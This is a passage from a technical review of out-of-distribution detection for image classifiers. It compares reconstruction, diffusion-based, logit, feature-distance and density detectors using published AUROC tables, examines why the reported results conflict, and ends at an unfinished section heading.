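Like ordinary softmax, these probabilities only compare the known classes with one another, so CSSR needs a separate score to detect unknown inputs. Reconstruction error alone would be misleading because, as Zhou also found, the weak features of unknown objects are easy to reconstruct. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the error by the square of the features' total size. The first division corrects for weak features, and the second favors strong ones. They then add two scores that don't use reconstruction. One measures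 whether the active features are typical of the predicted class, and the other whether they tend to occur together in that class.

CSSR's published AUROCs combine all three scores, so they do not show how much reconstruction contributes. One variant reverses the sign of $\gamma$, so that the autoencoder for the correct class learns to have the largest error instead of the smallest. Its AUROC is almost the same as the original's, 0.915 instead of 0.913 on CIFAR-10 and 0.819 instead of 0.823 on TinyImageNet. This suggests that accurate reconstruction of known classes may not be essential. The differences in error between classes and the useful features the classifier learns during training seem to matter more.

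### A better ordinary classifier

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether these methods outperformed the baseline only because it was poorly trained. They kept a standard small network but trained it for longer, with more data augmentation and slight label smoothing. They also replaced the highest softmax probability with the largest logit, which retains information about the magnitude of the features. The table compares their AUROCs with those of the reconstruction methods. CIFAR+50 uses four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown.

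| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, original training | 0.677 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| CROSR | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.589 |
| C2AE | 0.895 | 0.937 | 0.748 |
| CSSR | 0.913 | 0.962 | 0.823 |
| Softmax, better training | 0.901 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Largest logit, better training | 0.936 | 0.965 | 0.830 |

Better training alone raised softmax above C2AE on all three tests, and when the largest logit was used as the score, the ordinary classifier also beat CSSR. The teams used different networks and training procedures, so the small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. But most of the original gap between softmax and the reconstruction methods, which had looked like strong evidence for reconstruction, is gone. Huang and colleagues published after Vaze and colleagues, but their main comparison still lists softmax at 0.577 on TinyImageNet.

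Reconstruction might still improve a well-trained classifier. Vaze and colleagues applied their training to two other open-set methods, neither based on reconstruction. The stronger one, which learns points in the feature space that represent what each class is not, also improved and ended up almost level with the largest-logit baseline on average. That makes a large extra gain from reconstruction seem less likely, but confirming this would require a direct test.

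Vaze and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. This figure is somewhat inflated because it pools several datasets, and an easy dataset such as MNIST produces high values of both. Their ImageNet results are more informative because all the networks have the same known classes. The correlation across different network designs was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. It was at least 0.99 for both kinds of unknown class within one family of networks.

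They explain the link by arguing that a classifier that generalises better should also be better calibrated, and so less confident about unknown objects. But calibration concerns inputs from the training distribution and guarantees nothing about a new class. Dietterich and Guyer's account seems more convincing. A more accurate classifier has probably learned more informative features, so there are more features that an unknown object can lack.

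### What counts as a new class

Another weakness of the older tests is that a network could reject unfamiliar images by their colour or background, without recognising that the object is new. For example, it might learn four kinds of vehicle from CIFAR-10 and then have to reject bees and babies from CIFAR-100. MNIST is also so easy that it can't separate good methods from poor ones. Even the original softmax baseline has an AUROC of 0.978 with six known digits. Spigler's open-set results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on harder images.

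Vaze and colleagues propose the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which the unknown classes are other species of bird, models of car, types of aircraft or categories of ImageNet. They sort the unknown classes into easier and harder groups by how closely each resembles the known classes. For birds, the AUROC of the largest logit fell from 0.883 on the easier group to 0.793 on the harder one.

Openness matters much less than the difficulty of the ImageNet group. With 1,000 known ImageNet classes, increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered performance by only about 0.6 percentage points. This raises openness from 0.29 to 0.70 by Spigler's formula, slightly more than going from five known digits to one does. Switching from the easier to the harder ImageNet group, with openness unchanged, lowered performance by 5 to 6 points. The two experiments aren't quite equivalent, because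 Spigler increased openness by removing known digits, which also left his networks with less training data. Still, a test that varies only the number of classes can miss most of what makes open-set recognition difficult.

The harder ImageNet group is SSB-Hard, which was still difficult for Karmacharya and colleagues' detector in 2026. Newer models also make it harder to ensure that pretraining excluded the unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues avoided ImageNet pretraining for their bird, car and aircraft tests because ImageNet contains some of the same classes. But the vision transformer in their ImageNet test was pretrained on data that included the supposedly unknown classes, and it did better than its accuracy on the known classes would predict.

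## Denoising at many noise levels with diffusion models

Spigler had to choose one noise level for his autoencoder. A diffusion model avoids this choice because one network learns to remove noise at many levels. People mostly use diffusion models to generate images, by starting with pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Because each step is denoising, the same network can also help detect unfamiliar inputs.

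### One network for every noise level

A diffusion model is trained like a denoising autoencoder, except that each example gets a random noise level $\sigma$, from almost nothing to enough to hide the image. The network receives $\sigma$ as an extra input. The residual formula holds at every noise level, so one network gives the slope and curvature of the log-density at each level. Some diffusion models predict the noise instead of the clean image, or shrink the image while adding noise, but a simple rescaling converts between these forms.

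Most of these detectors also add noise to the test image before denoising it. A valid test image then looks just like a training input, unlike the clean images that Spigler's network received at test time.

Denoising at different noise levels reveals different features of an image. Suppose Gaussian data have a standard deviation of 1 in a coarse direction, such as overall brightness, and 0.1 in a fine one, such as the texture of a small patch. At a distance $a$ from the mean in a direction with standard deviation $s$, the log-density gradient has length $a / (s^2 + \sigma^2)$. The table compares two inputs, one five standard deviations from the mean in the coarse direction and the other five standard deviations from it in the fine direction.

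| Noise level | Gradient for the unusual fine detail | Gradient for the unusual coarse structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The gradient responds mainly to fine detail when there is little noise, and more to coarse structure when a lot of noise has removed that detail.

Extra noise stops helping beyond some point. Javid and colleagues prove that, for data made up of Gaussian clusters, the ideal denoiser eventually returns the average training image for every input as noise increases. The reconstruction error is then the distance from that average image, and the uncertainty about the clean image is the same for every input.

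### Gradients, reconstructions and paths

*MSMA* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) is the closest of these detectors to a plain reconstruction error. It measures the length of an image's gradient at several noise levels and checks whether the resulting list of numbers resembles the lists from valid images. This is safer than assuming that less familiar images have longer gradients. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a model trained on CIFAR-10, gradients tend to be shorter for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 pictures.

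DDPM-OOD, from a 2022 preprint by Graham and colleagues, adds different amounts of noise to an image, reconstructs it from each noisy version and measures how similar the reconstructions are to the original. Almost any image should come back nearly unchanged when little noise is added, but with more noise the model has to fill in missing detail from what it learned in training, so it has more chances to get an unfamiliar image wrong.

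LMD (Liu et al., 2023) instead hides parts of the image and has the model fill them in, a technique called inpainting. A model trained on faces, for example, should fill a gap in a face plausibly but might put something face-like into a picture of a house. LMD needs about 10,000 network evaluations per image, compared with 350 for DDPM-OOD.

DiffPath (2024), by Heng, Thiery and Soh, follows the path along which a diffusion model would carry an image from clean to noisy, instead of comparing the image with its reconstruction. It measures the gradient and how fast it changes along the path. Ten evaluations of the model are enough, but each depends on the one before. DiffPath uses the same diffusion model for every task, even if that model was trained on different images from those the user regards as familiar.

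GEPC (2026), by Rouzoumka and colleagues, tests whether the denoiser treats an image and its transformed copies consistently.

### Slope and curvature in SCOPED

SCOPED combines the length of the gradient with the curvature of the log-density. Barkley and colleagues define the ratio

$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \log p(x) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{tr} \nabla^2 \log p(x)}$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the curvature over all directions. In practice $p$ is the density of the noisy data at a chosen level.

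The numerator and denominator have the same average over samples from $p$. To see this, differentiate $\log p$ twice:

$$\nabla^2 \log p = \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p} - (\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^\top$$

Averaging the first term on the right over $p$ gives the integral of $\nabla^2 p$, which is 0 for a smooth density that vanishes far away. Taking the trace of what remains gives the result. This result doesn't guarantee that the ratio is near 1 for each sample, because that also requires both quantities to vary little from sample to sample.

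For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$ in each of $D$ directions, the gradient is $-x/s^2$ and the total curvature is $-D/s^2$, so

$$T(x) = \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{D s^2}$$

In the earlier example of 784 independent pixels with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 95% of samples have a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. The table gives the ratio for the four inputs from that example.

| Input | Ratio |
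|---|---|
| The mean image | 0 |
| A typical sample moved halfway to the mean | 0.25 |
| A typical sample | 1 |
| The mean image with eight pixels changed by 1 | 1.02 |

The ratio flags the first two inputs as unfamiliar, although reconstruction error rated them as more familiar than real samples. It misses the last input for the same reason reconstruction error did.

Adding noise weakens the test. At a noise level of 0.2, the mean image has a ratio of about 0.80, still four standard deviations below normal. At a noise level of 1, the ratio is about 0.99 and the mean image passes, because nearly all the measured deviation comes from the noise.

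### Two uses of curvature

Barkley and colleagues do not cite Spigler, and they start from the idea of a typical set, not from overgeneralisation. Even so, the two detectors use the same two quantities. Spigler's $\gamma$ is the average of $\partial r_i / \partial x_i - 1$ over the $D$ pixels, so the residual formula gives

$$T(x) = -\frac{\lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2}{\sigma^2 D\, \gamma(x)}$$

Spigler's score uses the curvature only when $\gamma$ is positive. SCOPED also uses it in the normal case, where $\gamma$ is negative, to measure how long the residual should be. Spigler's score gives a residual of 0 the highest possible confidence unless $\gamma$ is positive, but SCOPED treats it as abnormal.

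Like Spigler's score, SCOPED can miss a gap between two groups of data because it averages the curvature over all directions. In the earlier example of two clusters in 784 dimensions, an ideal denoiser gives an expected ratio of about 1.02 for an input that is halfway between the clusters and varies normally in the other 783 directions.

### From the ratio to a detector

Calculating $J$, the full table of derivatives of the gradient, would be slow for an image, so SCOPED estimates its trace with a random vector $v$ whose entries are, for instance, +1 or −1 with equal probability. On average, $v^\top J v$ equals the trace, because the products of different entries of $v$ average to 0. A single random vector is often enough, and it takes about as much computation as one more pass through the network.

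The ratio of a valid image is not always near 1 in practice, so Barkley and colleagues calibrate it on valid images. They calculate each image's ratio, place a small Gaussian curve at each value and average the curves to get a smooth density $h$. The OOD score of a new image is $-\log h(T(x))$, which is high for any ratio that is rare among valid images, whether too large or too small. They do this at two noise levels, one very low and one in the middle of the range, and keep the higher score.

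Calibration is especially important because SCOPED, like DiffPath, uses one diffusion model for all its image tests. That model was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, its pictures are outside the model's training distribution, so the argument for a ratio near 1 does not apply to them. The detector then only tests whether a new picture affects a model of faces the same way CIFAR-10 pictures do. This can still work, but it is harder to predict when it will.

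The noise level can greatly affect detection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CelebA as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 0.280 at one middle level and 0.867 at the next level tested. Barkley and colleagues choose the levels from valid data alone and describe the method as robust to the choice. That is true of some averages but not of this pair.

They also multiply the ratio by the sign of the sum of the gradient's entries, to correct what they call a sign ambiguity. This sign shows whether the denoiser would brighten or darken the noisy image overall, according to the residual formula. The ratio needs no correction in theory, so the sign probably acts as extra evidence. Including it raised the average AUROC from 0.870 to 0.892 at the two noise levels used in the main test, but the effect on individual pairs was much larger, improving some and worsening others. The AUROC rose from 0.602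 to 0.924 with CelebA as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, but fell from 0.863 to 0.468 with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### The most uncertain directions

A detector can avoid the problem with the average by looking at the directions in which the curvature is most unusual. EigenScore does this using the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, which follows from the denoiser's Jacobian. The largest eigenvalues of this covariance measure the uncertainty about the clean image in the directions where it is greatest. EigenScore sums the three largest eigenvalues at each of several noise levels, standardises each sum using valid images and adds the results. A high total suggests an unfamiliar image.

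To find these directions without calculating the whole Jacobian, Shoushtari and colleagues begin with random ones:

1. Move the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along each direction, and denoise both versions.
2. Use the difference between the two outputs as the new direction. The denoiser stretches the most uncertain directions most, so the new direction lies closer to them.
3. Make the new directions perpendicular to one another, so that they don't all converge on the same one, and repeat.

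With the same settings for all 12 pairs of datasets, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.652 for the average denoising error.

The theory behind it is less convincing. Shoushtari and colleagues show that a denoiser trained on other data makes larger errors on a given set of images than one trained on the right data. They conclude that a single denoiser must make larger errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But this conclusion compares two sets of images, and the unfamiliar ones may be easier to denoise, as a later analysis by Javid and colleagues, including Shoushtari, shows. The EigenScore paper also claims that all the eigenvalues approach $\sigma^2$ as the noise grows. In the one-number example, the remaining variance instead approaches 0.01, the variance of the data. The practical advice to avoid very high noise still holds, because the eigenvalues stop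 depending on the input in either case.

### Reconstruction error and sensitive features

DUO, the detector by Javid and colleagues, combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the diffusion model's features are to changes in the noisy image. It uses features from an intermediate layer because later layers may cancel out useful differences. To measure sensitivity, DUO moves the noisy image by 0.1 forwards and backwards along each of 32 random directions, records how the features change, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of those changes.

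Javid and colleagues set up the detector using only 500 valid images. To choose the layer, they rotate these images or turn them upside down, and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. From five noise levels, they then keep the three at which the sensitivity varies least between valid images. Finally, they standardise both measures and combine them:

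$$S = w\, z_R + (1 - w)\, z_J$$

Here $z_R$ is the standardised reconstruction error and $z_J$ the standardised sensitivity. The weight $w$, also estimated using the altered images, is 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA. Rotated pictures are a reasonable stand-in for unfamiliar ones when the familiar pictures have a natural upright position, but probably a poor one when the familiar pictures are microscope images of cells.

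Across the 12 pairs, the average AUROC was 0.704 for the reconstruction error alone, 0.856 for the sensitivity alone and 0.897 for the combination. The reconstruction error did worst at detecting house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its AUROC was 0.148, while the sensitivity reached 0.988. When Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using examples from another unfamiliar dataset instead of rotated images, the average rose to 0.920, so rotated images don't always lead to the best choice.

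### Scores and run times

Javid and colleagues compared the detectors on CelebA, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, using each in turn as the familiar set and the other three as unfamiliar. The table shows the average AUROC over these 12 pairs, results for the two hardest comparisons between similar pictures, and the time to score one image on an Nvidia A100 processor.

| Detector | Average | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 unfamiliar | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar | Seconds per image |
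|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.28 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 3.62 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.15 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.29 |
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 190.85 |
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.553 | 0.446 | not reported |

DUO has the best average, and only DUO and EigenScore do well at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 is familiar. When CIFAR-100 is familiar, even these two are not much better than chance. Each comparison used only 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar test images, so the standard error in these two columns is about 0.01 to 0.02, and the differences there between DUO and EigenScore are weak evidence that either method is better.

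DUO is not the best method on every pair of datasets. When CIFAR-100 was familiar and CelebA unfamiliar, its AUROC was 0.544, compared with 0.887 for DiffPath.

In a separate test on similar pictures, Javid and colleagues added TinyImageNet as an unfamiliar set. Over the four pairs, DUO had an average AUROC of 0.835, EigenScore 0.794, DiffPath 0.754 and DDPM-OOD 0.527. DiffPath separated TinyImageNet from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 almost perfectly (0.993 and 0.995) but could hardly tell the two CIFAR collections apart. TinyImageNet pictures are larger and had to be shrunk for the test, so DiffPath may have detected traces of the shrinking rather than the new objects.

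DUO takes about as long as DiffPath, even though it needs 197 network evaluations per image and DiffPath needs only ten. DUO's evaluations don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do many at once, while DiffPath has to do its ten in sequence. Of DUO's evaluations, 192 come from moving the image both ways along 32 directions at three noise levels, and the other five measure the reconstruction error. None of the run times includes training a diffusion model on the familiar data, which Javid and colleagues acknowledge may be expensive or impossible when data are scarce.

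### Why published results conflict

For DDPM-OOD with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.390, which is worse than chance, while Javid and colleagues list a very good 0.944. The disagreement extends well beyond this pair. Leaving out pairs with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, both papers cover the same nine pairs of datasets, and the table shows the averages over these nine.

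| Detector | Barkley and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | 0.918 | 0.813 |
| SCOPED | 0.892 | 0.803 |
| LMD | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.742 | 0.886 |

DDPM-OOD moves from last place to first. The harder pairs therefore account for only about a third of the gap between SCOPED's published average of 0.892 and the 0.756 that Javid and colleagues report.

Neither paper appears to report new runs of DDPM-OOD. Barkley and colleagues took their baseline figures, including the 0.390, from the DiffPath paper. The DDPM-OOD figures in the DUO paper are identical to those Shoushtari and colleagues had already published, so the two tables with 0.944 are not independent evidence. Shoushtari and colleagues used the official DDPM-OOD code with diffusion models they trained themselves.

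The training data may explain part of the conflict. Barkley and colleagues use the CelebA model for their own detector, whatever the familiar set is. The comparisons by Shoushtari and by Javid mostly use a model trained on each familiar set, although DiffPath keeps a CelebA model. If the 0.390 also came from a model trained on faces, it would not be very surprising, because neither CIFAR-10 pictures nor house numbers look like faces, and house numbers are easier to denoise. But Barkley and colleagues don't state which model produced it.

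Resizing probably matters more for other pairs. Barkley and colleagues, following the DiffPath paper, first shrink the larger pictures to the size of the smaller ones and then enlarge both to the size the model needs. Both sets end up equally blurred, so a detector can't separate them by sharpness. Javid and colleagues resize everything to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers are already that size, so neither procedure should make one set blurrier than the other. CelebA photographs are much larger, so results on them could depend heavily on the procedure.

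How the reconstruction error is computed can matter even more. In the DUO paper, DDPM-OOD has an AUROC of 0.944 on this pair and DUO's own reconstruction error has an AUROC of 0.148, although both use diffusion models to reconstruct the same kinds of pictures. DDPM-OOD takes many denoising steps and uses a perceptual measure of similarity, while DUO's error comes from a single step at each noise level and compares pixels. DDPM-OOD can fail in the same way on other data. Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.208 for it with ImageNet pictures as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one.

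EigenScore's average also depends on how users choose its settings. Shoushtari and colleagues report an average of 0.869 after choosing the noise levels separately for each pair, using validation images that included unfamiliar ones. With one fixed setting, the average was 0.834, close to the 0.838 in the DUO paper. The AUROC fell most for CIFAR-100 against CelebA, from 0.700 to 0.448. The lower average better indicates performance on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has anticipated.

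MSMA is missing from both the EigenScore and DUO comparisons. In the figures that Barkley and colleagues took from the DiffPath paper, it had the highest average of all the diffusion-based detectors, 0.928, with only ten network evaluations. DDPM-OOD's results changed so much between the two sets of tests that MSMA might do much worse under the second, but as the simplest of these detectors it should at least be included.

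## Comparison with detectors that read the classifier

Unlike a denoising autoencoder, some detectors need no network besides the trained classifier. They calculate an OOD score from the classifier's logits or from the features in its last hidden layer, usually with almost no extra computation.

### Four scores from one classifier

The baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed is the highest softmax probability. Many later detectors start from the energy score, which Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, write as

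$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

where a high value means familiar. This is close to the largest logit whenever one logit clearly exceeds the others.

Two other scores use the features $f(x)$ instead of the logits. The Mahalanobis score uses the same distance that Denouden and colleagues applied to an autoencoder's code, but squares it and measures it from the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k\, (f(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_k)$$

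Here $\mu_k$ is the mean feature vector of class $k$ and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix of the training features. The nearest-neighbour score, usually called KNN, is the distance from $f(x)$ to nearby training examples in feature space.

Suppose the car-and-truck classifier has two features. Its "truck" logit is twice the first feature, and its "car" logit is twice the second. Four training trucks have the features (5, 0), (5, 2), (7, 0) and (7, 2), and four cars have (0, 5), (0, 7), (2, 5) and (2, 7). Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so the Mahalanobis distance to a class mean equals the ordinary distance.

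| Input | Features | Softmax | Energy score | Distance to nearest class mean | Distance to nearest training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck | (6, 1) | 99.995% | 12.0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Pickup truck, slightly car-like | (4, 3) | 88% | 8.1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Dog | (2.5, 0.5) | 98% | 5.0 | 3.54 | 2.55 |
| Locomotive | (10, 1) | almost 100% | 20.0 | 4.00 | 3.16 |

Softmax rates the dog as more familiar than the pickup truck, a valid but ambiguous input. The energy score corrects this because the dog's logits are small. But the locomotive's truck feature is excessively large, so both logit scores rate it as the most familiar input, while both distances flag it as unfamiliar. None of the four scores could detect an unfamiliar object whose features happened to be (6, 1).

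The energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits, which training doesn't directly control. Adding 5 to every logit raises the score by 5 without changing the classification loss. The score works when unfamiliar objects produce weaker features, as Dietterich and Guyer found, but minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that they will.

### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried reconstruction in 2016, a year before Spigler. Their abnormality module adds a decoder to the classifier and works as follows:

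1. Train the classifier and the decoder together on familiar examples.
2. Freeze both, and calculate the squared difference between each input value and its reconstruction.
3. Train a small additional network to tell clean training examples from distorted ones, using these differences along with information from the classifier.
4. Use that network's output as the score of a new input.

The abnormality module's design resembles Spigler's shared encoder, but the module treats noisy inputs as examples of unfamiliar ones, whereas Spigler's network learns to remove the noise. The module also learns how to turn the reconstruction error into a score, so it needs no formula with a hand-set $\alpha$.

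On MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the module with blurred, rotated and noisy digits as the distorted examples. Its average AUROC over five unfamiliar collections was 1.00 after rounding, compared with 0.93 for softmax. Those collections were easy, and one consisted of Gaussian noise, which had also been added to digits in training. The speech results are more convincing because the module was trained on recordings with artificial noise and tested on recordings with background sounds from places such as airports and restaurants, as well as on Chinese speech. The average AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.97. The background sounds hardly affected the classifier's error rate, which explains why softmax detected them poorly. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test the module without its decoder, so the reconstruction may account for only part of the improvement.

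### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure extends the idea of training on unfamiliar examples to the classifier itself. The user collects a set of unfamiliar inputs and adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

The second term is smallest when the classifier gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers and is unrelated to Spigler's $\alpha$. Hein and colleagues used much the same method with noise images, while outlier exposure typically uses real pictures.

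Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, using outliers from a reduced version of ImageNet. Detection improved on most collections of new objects but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. The classifier's accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes also fell by more than 10% across their tests. The training had lowered its confidence on a wide range of unusual pictures, including some it should still have labelled.

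Adding an "other" class had a similar limit. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples, could reject bottles and cans. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like anything in the "other" class.

### What each family needs

The table compares these detectors with the ones based on denoising and with density models, which estimate $p(x)$ directly.

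| Family | Labels | Extra training | Cost per input | What it measures | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, energy | Needed | None | Almost none | How clearly or strongly a known class fits | A new object with strong familiar features |
| Feature distance | Needed for class means, not for nearest neighbours | None if a suitable network exists | A few distances, or a search through stored examples | Distance from the training features | A new object whose distinguishing features the network ignores |
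| Outlier training | Needed, plus outliers | Retraining the classifier | Almost none | Resemblance to the collected outliers | Unfamiliar inputs unlike those outliers |
| Denoising autoencoder | Not needed | One autoencoder | About one more network pass | How much denoising changes the input | Inputs that are easy to denoise |
| Diffusion model | Not needed | One large model, unless a pretrained one will do | From a few to about 10,000 network passes | Behaviour at several noise levels | Depends on the score and noise levels |
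| Density model | Not needed | One density model | One pass or many | How densely the data lie around the input | Simple inputs with a high density |

Detectors that use the classifier differ little in running time. *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports timing tests in which most took between 1 and 1.7 times as long as softmax, including the time to run the classifier. RankFeat, the slowest, took 3 to 5 times as long.

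### Results on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a benchmark that supplies trained classifiers, fixed collections of unfamiliar pictures and a division into near-OOD and far-OOD. Version 1.5 covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, and a version of ImageNet with 200. Wang and Xiao ran 18 detectors on it, or 16 on the full ImageNet. Besides the scores already described, the next two tables include these four:

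- RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis score.
- CTM, which measures the angle between an input's features and the nearest class mean.
- Scale, which rescales the features before calculating the energy score.
- ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

For near-OOD pictures, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
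|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.760 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.809 | 0.759 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.802 | not run |
| RMDS | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.765 |
| CTM | 0.895 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Scale | 0.826 | 0.810 | 0.814 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.750 | not run |

For far-OOD pictures, they were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.852 |
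| Energy | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| KNN | 0.930 | 0.824 | not run |
| RMDS | 0.913 | 0.829 | 0.870 |
| CTM | 0.917 | 0.826 | 0.952 |
| Scale | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.965 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.817 | not run |

Progress since 2016 has been uneven. For far-OOD images on ImageNet, Scale closes about three quarters of the gap between softmax's AUROC and a perfect score. For near-OOD images on CIFAR-100, the best of the 18 detectors reaches an AUROC of only 0.814, hardly more than softmax. The best detector also depends on the dataset, since Scale leads on ImageNet but does worse than softmax on CIFAR-10.

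None of the 18 detectors trains an autoencoder or a diffusion model, so these tables can't show how Spigler's score would compare. ViM comes closest, because it isolates a part of the features whose length is the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder. It has the highest far-OOD result on CIFAR-10 and the second-lowest near-OOD result on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with how feature-space autoencoders did in other tests. The published results for diffusion-based detectors come from different test images and procedures, so ranking them against these figures would be misleading.

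Small differences in scores are unreliable even within OpenOOD. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) lists RMDS at 0.898 for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, while Wang and Xiao report 0.862. The two papers' KNN scores agree to within rounding, though.

The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of score. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on two newer ImageNet classifiers, Swin-B (a transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network). Their five far-OOD collections differ from OpenOOD's. On Swin-B, KNN had an average AUROC of 0.870, the energy score 0.625 and Scale only 0.285, which means Scale usually rated unfamiliar pictures as more familiar than valid ones. On ConvNeXt-B, the energy score reached 0.873 and Scale 0.881.

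DAVIS changes the features rather than the score. Most classifiers average each feature over the whole picture, which hides whether the feature was weak everywhere or strong in one spot. DAVIS adds a multiple of the feature's standard deviation across the picture to this mean, which raised KNN's average on Swin-B to 0.916.

Catalyst, an earlier method from the same team, multiplies an existing score by a number based on similar statistics. On far-OOD collections for CIFAR-10, it accepted 13.2% of unfamiliar pictures at the 95% setting, compared with 19.7% for the best existing detector tested. It was marginally better than Scale at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

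### Why a high density can mislead

Nguyen and colleagues hoped that a generative model could discount confident labels where $p(x)$ is low. But in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues showed that such models can give unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood (the density the model assigns to an input) than familiar ones.

This can happen even if the model is perfect. Take the earlier Gaussian data with 784 independent pixels, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose that unfamiliar images have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.05, like low-contrast copies. Their log-density under the familiar distribution is higher on average by

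$$\frac{784}{2}\left(1 - \frac{0.05^2}{0.1^2}\right) = 294$$

which is a factor of about $10^{128}$ in density. The unfamiliar images lie closer to the densest point, where familiar samples almost never fall. Järve and colleagues give this as one reason for the failure. Another is that the likelihood of a picture depends heavily on low-level details, which say little about the object it shows.

Density also depends on how the inputs are recorded. If an input is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then the inputs 0.1 and 1 have the same density. If someone records the square of the number instead, the density is ten times as high at the first input as at the second, although the inputs are the same.

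Järve and colleagues therefore asked whether density works better in a classifier's feature space. They trained a diffusion model on the features of OpenOOD's ResNet-18 classifiers and derived three scores from it. The first is the likelihood of the features. The second comes from following the model's path from the features to noise and calculating the endpoint's density under the noise distribution. The third uses denoising directly. They add noise to the features, measure how well the model predicts that noise given each of the five most likely classes, and check whether the prediction is much better for one class than for the others.

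The table shows the AUROCs, with a single Gaussian fitted to the same features for comparison. The last row gives the best result in each column from six existing detectors.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the features | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Density of the endpoint | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
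| Denoising error by class | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Best existing detector | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.837 | 0.939 |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihoods perform close to the best existing detectors, so density can be useful for detection. On ImageNet-200, the likelihood of the features is barely better than chance at detecting near-OOD images, and even a single Gaussian does better. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. They may be right, but they did not train a larger one, so the conclusion that feature space suits density-based detection is based mainly on the CIFAR results.

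The denoising error is the closest score to a reconstruction score in these OpenOOD results, and it performs much better on ImageNet-200. But because the score compares errors across classes, it measures how much better one class fits than the others, much as softmax does. A large error for every class would not by itself cause an input to be rejected.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

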